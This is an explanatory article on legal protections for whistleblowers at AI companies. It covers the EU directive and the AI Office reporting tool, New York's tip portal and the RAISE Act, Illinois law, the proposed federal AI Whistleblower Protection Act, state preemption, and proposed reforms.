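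The EU's whistleblowing directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Besides staff and contractors, it covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for the report. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, since both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI. Under the directive, the employer has to prove that it had a good reason for any harm it did to the reporter. An employee may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Each member state writes its own version of these rules, so compensation and penalties vary.

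The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write to it anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can reply and ask questions through a secure inbox. Ganz and Koch, who advised on the tool, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not protect people for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

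A report to the AI Office can lead the Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, while California can seek at most $1 million for one breach of SB 53.

But the biggest AI developers are American, and most of their engineers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe. If her employer then fires her, an American court is unlikely to apply French or Irish employment law to her job, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. She would be safer if she also reported to California's attorney general.

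### New York asks for reports

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to tell her office about dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct by AI companies (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). The office accepts these reports through a secure, confidential web portal.

The portal gives workers somewhere to send a report, but their protection comes from New York's general labour law. That law covers contractors as well as employees. It protects reports of breaches of law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if the danger doesn't threaten 50 people. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions such as when she reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence. An engineer in New York can therefore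 report an open sandbox more safely than one in California, even though California has a whistleblower law written for AI.

The attorney general's power to act on a report depends on what the report concerns. New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable security for personal data, would fit a complaint that too many engineers can read users' messages, but it is a poor fit for a report of stolen model weights, which are the company's own property rather than personal data. Mondaq adds that the office plans to use a federal anti-hacking law, which might help if an AI agent breaks into somebody else's computers.

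From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will give the office more grounds to act by requiring large AI developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report safety and security incidents. An employee who knows that her company has hidden an incident will then be able to report a breach of the law without arguing about how dangerous the incident was. An earlier version of the bill contained its own protections for employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Lawmakers appear to have dropped these protections before passing the bill, which leaves employees with the general law.

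In November New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to the rest of her office. Without that expertise, staff may not understand a report about access controls well enough to use it. The unit was still hiring lawyers late that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), so reports that arrived in the autumn may not have been read promptly.

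Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as part of a de facto national standard for reporting incidents. Under that standard companies report their own incidents, and SB 315 may not protect an employee who makes a report herself. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act may still protect her. Since 2025 it has covered employees who believe in good faith that they are reporting a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

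### What the federal bill would add

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the engineer who finds the stolen weights better protection than SB 53 does. It covers any lapse that exposes leading AI technology to theft, so she would not have to predict what the thief will do or show that the company broke a promise. It also sets no minimum employer size, so it would protect staff at a small firm that stores another company's weights.

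It covers only technology comparable to the state of the art at the time of the lapse. A model from two years earlier might not qualify, even if it could still help a criminal. In that case, an engineer who found the model's weights exposed would have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a danger.

Under the bill, no contract or company policy could waive the rights it creates, and an employer could not force a whistleblower into arbitration first. Its ban on retaliation also covers former staff and the terms of "post-employment". Under such a law, OpenAI could not have used the exit agreements it dropped in 2024 to punish a former engineer for telling Congress about exposed weights. Threatening her vested shares over that report would probably count as retaliation. The company could still have tried to enforce the agreement if she had told a newspaper, because the bill does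 not protect reports to the press.

Whistleblowers could miss the deadlines in the proposed federal AI whistleblower bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but that period applies only to suing in court, and it shrinks to three years from the time the whistleblower knew, or should have known, the key facts. Before she can sue, she has to complain to the Department of Labor and wait 180 days. The bill borrows the procedure for those complaints from AIR21, the aviation law, which allows 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies which deadline applies to the complaint, an engineer who waits four months because she has read that she has six years may lose her claim.

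If double back pay excludes equity, it would roughly match what an AI engineer would have earned by keeping her job. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity and the remaining $240,000 to $312,000 or so in cash. For a year out of work, an engineer would receive between $480,000 and $624,000 based on cash alone, or about $1.1 million with equity included. Ganz and Koch think she could probably recover lost equity under existing court decisions, but they want this written into the law.

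### Grassley's attempt at fast passage

The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. Twenty-two groups had written to the chairman of the responsible committee in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley). The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked fast passage of two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's was probably one of them, but it is not clear who objected to it or why.

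At the start of December there was no public sign that the bill had advanced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Similar protections could instead be added to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to that bill in June, which they considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

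*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. That may not change the whistleblower bill's prospects much, because the bill already had three sponsors from each party. But Democrats will control which bills reach the floor, and many of them have promised closer oversight of AI companies.

### Could a federal law displace the state ones?

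The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no clause that would displace state law, so an engineer in California could use both. Other bills threaten state protections. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban, it would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but it would leave general consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws in place. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

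Such a law could weaken California's protections without mentioning whistleblowers. The general state law would probably survive because it applies to every industry. But if Congress removed a company's duty under state law to follow its own security framework, an employee who reported that the company had failed to follow it would no longer be reporting a breach of state law. The engineer with the download log, for example, would lose her best argument. The effect would depend on what replaced that duty. Sayidali and colleagues say that the Great American AI Act contains its own whistleblower protections, though they consider Grassley's stronger.

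By November, Trahan was reworking the draft's section on frontier models, now a separate bill called the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under Trahan's version, California could keep its rules if they were at least as strict, though courts might have to decide whether a law that protects fewer people but requires an anonymous channel is "less strict".

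### What a better law would include

Ganz and Koch and LawAI agree on most of what is missing. Both want to protect outside evaluators, who test models for a living but are not the developer's employees. Both also want employees to be able to report serious dangers whatever route the harm might take, and they want the agencies that receive reports to have technical experts. Ganz and Koch would go further in several ways:

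- cover "duty speech", meaning warnings that are part of someone's job, so that a company cannot say a security tester was only doing her work
- set fines as a share of revenue, with criminal penalties for managers who retaliate
- let foreign staff stay in the country while they pursue a claim, since losing a job can also mean losing a visa
- presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise

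Protection for duty speech, meaning reports employees make as part of their jobs, may matter most for security. Exposed model weights are often found by security engineers whose job is to look for them, and a law that treats their findings as routine work would fail to protect the best-informed reporters. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it defines covered employees by their responsibility for such risks.

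Employers have reasons to worry about a presumption of retaliation, which California already applies to reports of broken laws. If a company dismisses 2% of its staff for misconduct each year and 1,000 employees make reports, about five of them would lose their jobs within 90 days of reporting even without retaliation. The company would have to justify all five dismissals, and an employee who expected to be dismissed might file a report to gain protection. But the company holds the records that explain a dismissal, and it can produce them far more easily than the employee can prove her manager's motive.

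Mistaken reports also burden companies. Mondaq warns that concerns may reach New York's attorney general "whether well-founded or not", and that companies may have to preserve documents as soon as they expect an investigation. A company could spend weeks responding to a report of a theft that was actually a backup. Requiring a reasonable belief filters out some of these reports. A good internal channel may resolve others before they go outside the company, and Mondaq advises companies to check that theirs works.

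Employers' strongest objection concerns trade secrets, because a detailed report about weak security can itself help a thief. This is a better argument for controlling who receives a report than for limiting what employees may report. The federal bill would protect disclosures to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they could protect a description of how to reach a model's weights. A single office with secure systems would be safer. Ganz and Koch accept part of the objection. They advise American lawmakers against protecting disclosures to the public, even in an emergency, because such protection would have no precedent in the United States.

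No employee report made through SB 53's channels, the EU's tool or New York's portal has become public, though a confidential report might work well without ever becoming public. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures every year from January 2027. Those figures may have to be vague if few employees have used the law, because the attorney general cannot publish anything that would identify them.
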